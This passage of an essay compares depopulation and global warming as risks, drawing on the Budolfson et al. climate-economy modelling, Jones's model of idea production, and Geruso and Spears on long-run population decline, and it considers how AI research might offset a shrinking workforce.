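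Research on automation comes closest to testing Kak's mechanism. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found that in American areas with more industrial robots, fewer people married and married couples had fewer children, but births outside marriage rose and the overall birth rate did not change. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that births did fall where competition from imports destroyed men's factory jobs. Losing secure work can evidently discourage people from having children, but these were local shocks that left most other jobs intact. We can't infer from them how people would behave if machines did nearly everything, especially if governments shared out the income.

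Money alone does not seem to restore births. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to supporting marriage and parenthood in its 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate fell to 0.87 births per woman in 2025. This evidence comes from only one country and is more relevant to the cost of children than to job insecurity. Falling birth rates can also encourage automation because, as Wood Mackenzie points out, a shrinking workforce gives firms more reason to invest in it.

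### Musk's comparison with warming

In 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that population collapse from low birth rates was a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming, though he also called warming a major risk. *Peak human* quotes a stronger version of the claim: "Low birth rates will end civilisation."

Warming is already doing harm, while the United Nations expects two billion more people in 2100 than there are now. Even its low scenario projects 7.0 billion people in 2100, about as many as in 2011, when a shortage of people did not threaten civilisation. But the 2100 population would be much older, which would make pensions and care harder to provide. Japan gives some idea of this, with 29% of its people over 65 and only 11% under 15.

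*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how falling birth rates and warming compare as problems. The Musk Foundation and an American government health institute partly funded the work. The main results depend on published assumptions that anyone can check, so the funding is a reason to treat them with care, but not to dismiss them.

Budolfson and colleagues modified the climate-economy model DICE so that more workers produce more ideas, and children and retired people consume without producing. They compared two futures. In one, the population follows the United Nations' central projection to 2100, after which births converge to 1.66 per woman. In the other, every country with low fertility jumps to replacement fertility immediately and stays there, and world population eventually settles at about 13.5 billion. No known policy could produce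 such a jump, but the researchers chose it to give population the largest plausible effect on the climate.

The larger population is 17% bigger than the smaller one in 2100 and 90% bigger in 2200, when the difference is just over six billion people. The difference in temperature between the two scenarios is tiny unless emissions stay very high.

| Emissions per unit of output | Warming in 2200, shrinking population | Warming in 2200, larger population | Difference |
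|---|---|---|---|
| Fall quickly | just over 2°C | just over 2°C | less than 0.001°C |
| Fall as under current policies | 4.17°C | 4.25°C | 0.08°C |
| Fall very slowly | 5.89°C | 6.36°C | 0.47°C |

### Why the timing makes the difference small

A short formula shows the reason. Let E₀ be today's yearly emissions, d the rate at which emissions per person fall, and g the growth rate of the population. If both rates stay constant and d is larger than g, all future emissions add up to

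E₀ / (d − g)

If emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions will equal 50 years of emissions at today's rate. If the population holds steady, they will equal about 56 years. Past emissions equal roughly another 50 years, so a steady population raises the total of past and future emissions by only 5% or 6%. The increase is small because the extra people arrive over many decades, and by then each person emits much less.

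The result is similar in the low-birth scenario over this century. By 2100 it has 3.2 billion fewer people than the central projection, a cumulative difference of roughly 105 billion person-years. If each person kept emitting today's average of 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the smaller population would emit about 480 billion tonnes less, equivalent to around thirteen years of current emissions or a little over 0.2°C of warming. Any cut in emissions per person would shrink this difference, so falling birth rates are no substitute for climate policy.

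The extra 0.47°C of warming in the worst case deserves more attention than Budolfson and colleagues give it. If damage rises with the square of the warming, the larger population would suffer about 17% more climate damage in that future. They find that people are still better off on average in the long run, because a larger population produces more innovation.

### What fewer people would cost

Productivity in the larger population is about 3% higher in 2100 and more than 10% higher in 2200. Its working-age share also ends up about 2.5 percentage points higher. But it is poorer per person for the first several decades, because it has to raise the additional children before they can work.

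By comparison, the additional warming does little economic harm. Under current policies, it raises climate damage in 2200 by less than 4%. If that damage were a tenth of output, the extra loss would be less than 0.4% of output. Budolfson and colleagues tried 192 combinations of assumptions, including much greater climate damage and new ideas being harder to find. Income per person was eventually higher with the larger population in all of them.

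The study compares the benefits of more people with the harm from the warming those extra people would cause, which is a small part of all warming. Musk's claim compares depopulation with all warming, so the study doesn't prove him right. Budolfson and colleagues cite estimates that 3°C to 4°C of warming could cause yearly losses worth more than 10% of output, over three times the 3% productivity loss from a smaller population in 2100. With the mildest damage function in DICE-AI, under which 3°C costs 2.1% of output, the two losses would be about equal. By 2200, depopulation could cause the larger loss. Musk's comparison is therefore probably wrong for this century, and whether it holds after that depends on how much harm warming does.

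A larger population might eventually lead to a cooler planet. Once people can remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, the carbon already there is a fixed amount to clean up, and more people can share the cost. In an extension of the model where removal begins to exceed emissions in 2150, the temperature with a larger population matches the temperature with a smaller one after about sixty years and is lower from then on. This result depends on people in the 22nd century being willing to pay for removal, which the model can't test.

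### The case for a smaller population

Some arguments for welcoming the decline do not depend on temperature. More people need more land and water, and they leave less room for other species. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian news report, predicts that the coming peak will put pressure on the planet's carrying capacity, the economy and society. Budolfson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out biodiversity, animals and other kinds of pollution. Several of these harms depend more directly than warming does on how many people there are and how much they consume, and a later fall in population would not reverse extinctions.

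Smaller families may also invest more in each child. If a country with half as many children gave each of them a much better education, it might produce as many good researchers as before. The model also omits this effect, and including it could considerably reduce the estimated loss of innovation.

Some economists have found much larger climate benefits. Greg Casey and Oded Galor calculated in 2017 that lower fertility could cut yearly emissions by 35% by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues reply that this figure can be misleading even if it is correct, because it is a share of emissions in 2100, when most of the carbon causing the warming will already be in the air. They also argue that other studies assume populations can change faster than is realistic. One study compares populations of 8 and 12 billion in 2060, while the United Nations' 95% range for that year is 9.7 to 10.7 billion.

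Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* notes that in 1968 Paul and Anne Ehrlich predicted famine from overpopulation but did not foresee the advances in farming and health that let the population double. People who now predict ruin from too few births could also be overlooking advances in technology.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The strongest economic argument against depopulation comes from Charles Jones, whose equation for the production of ideas also underlies the models of an intelligence explosion. In a 2022 paper, cited by Budolfson and colleagues, he showed that economic growth may stop if the population keeps shrinking. This is the reverse of the mechanism that helped produce the hyperbolic growth of the past, when more people meant faster progress.

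Suppose a fixed share of people do research and twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Let β describe how quickly ideas get harder to find, g₀ today's productivity growth, and n the yearly rate at which the population shrinks. Productivity then approaches a ceiling, which as a multiple of today's level is

(1 + βg₀/n)^(1/β)

Budolfson and colleagues use a β of 3.1, which means that after productivity doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. The results below are for growth that starts at 1% a year.

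| Population | Productivity after 100 years | After 300 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1.58 | 2.12 | none |
| Shrinks 0.8% a year (1.66 births) | 1.45 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Shrinks 2.1% a year (1.1 births) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

After a century, people in a population shrinking at the American birth rate would be about 8% less productive than people in a stable one, but still far more productive than people today. Productivity growth would end so gradually that productivity would still be slightly below its ceiling after 300 years, when less than a tenth of the population would be left.

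### If machines do the research

Jones's result depends on the assumption that only people have ideas. If machines did the research, its pace would depend on chips and electricity, and a falling birth rate would no longer stop growth. AI could offset population decline without a singularity. If it made each researcher twice as productive, it would make up for 88 years of decline at 0.8% a year, though it would have to keep improving to offset a longer decline.

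In that case, the main benefit that Budolfson and colleagues find in a larger population would also mostly disappear. Extra people would add little warming and little innovation. The arguments for more births would then be mainly a younger age structure and the value of the additional lives, which the study deliberately leaves out.

An AI boom could also change the climate side of the comparison, because the timing argument works only if emissions per person fall. In the faster AI scenario that Ye, Tol and Wang modelled, emissions under weak climate policy reach 111 billion tonnes in 2100. That is nearly 11 tonnes for each of 10.2 billion people, more than twice today's average. Additional people would matter more in that scenario, although many of the emissions would come from computing, which need not grow with the population.

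If some research tasks continue to need people, Jones's problem would return, because the number of people who can do them would keep shrinking. AI that is excellent at research might also be poor at the physical work of looking after old people, which would leave countries with too few carers despite rapid scientific progress.

MIT's summary of *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two co-authors, concludes from the past seventy years that economies will depend on technology and policy as well as demographic change. Governments will probably learn much about AI before depopulation becomes costly. Even in the low scenario, the world's population does not fall below today's level until about the 2070s, later than most forecasts for human-level AI. The effects of ageing will come sooner, so pension and care systems need to change whatever happens with AI.

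### Depopulation and the very long run

Geruso and Spears look further ahead, and argue that humanity could dwindle until it became vulnerable to the kind of catastrophe that philosophers who care about the far future usually worry about. If the whole world settled at 1.66 births per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

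In that scenario, yearly births fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350, a level last seen in the 9th century. Because people now live much longer than they did then, 20 million births a year would still support about two billion people. By the simple calculation in the earlier table, the population would not fall below 300 million until the 2530s. A population of that size would be easier to wipe out than today's, but a lot could change in the five centuries before then.

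They are concerned because nothing obvious would stop the decline. They cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300, and know of no country where fertility fell to a low level and then returned to a lasting rate high enough to prevent depopulation. That record covers only a few generations, all in societies that depend on human workers. A singularity could change the cost of raising a child or how long people stay fertile, which would make the record a poor guide. Longer lives alone would not stop the decline, because they would raise the population only once, and it would then go on shrinking if births did.

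Some people expect religious or traditional groups with large families to grow until they reverse the trend. On the website After the Spike, the researchers respond that depopulation remains likely if even those groups come to want and have fewer than two children each. Birth rates have fallen in most such groups, but if a few small ones kept having large families, they would outgrow everyone else over several centuries.

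Geruso and Spears don't offer a remedy, because no government has yet shown that it can raise birth rates by much for long. They compare current knowledge of falling birth rates with climate science half a century ago, and ask for research into why people are having fewer children. Delay matters here, as it does with warming. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) show in *Long-term population projections* that the size at which the population finally settles depends on when births begin to recover. If the population shrinks by 0.8% a year, each fifty-year delay makes the eventual population about a third smaller.
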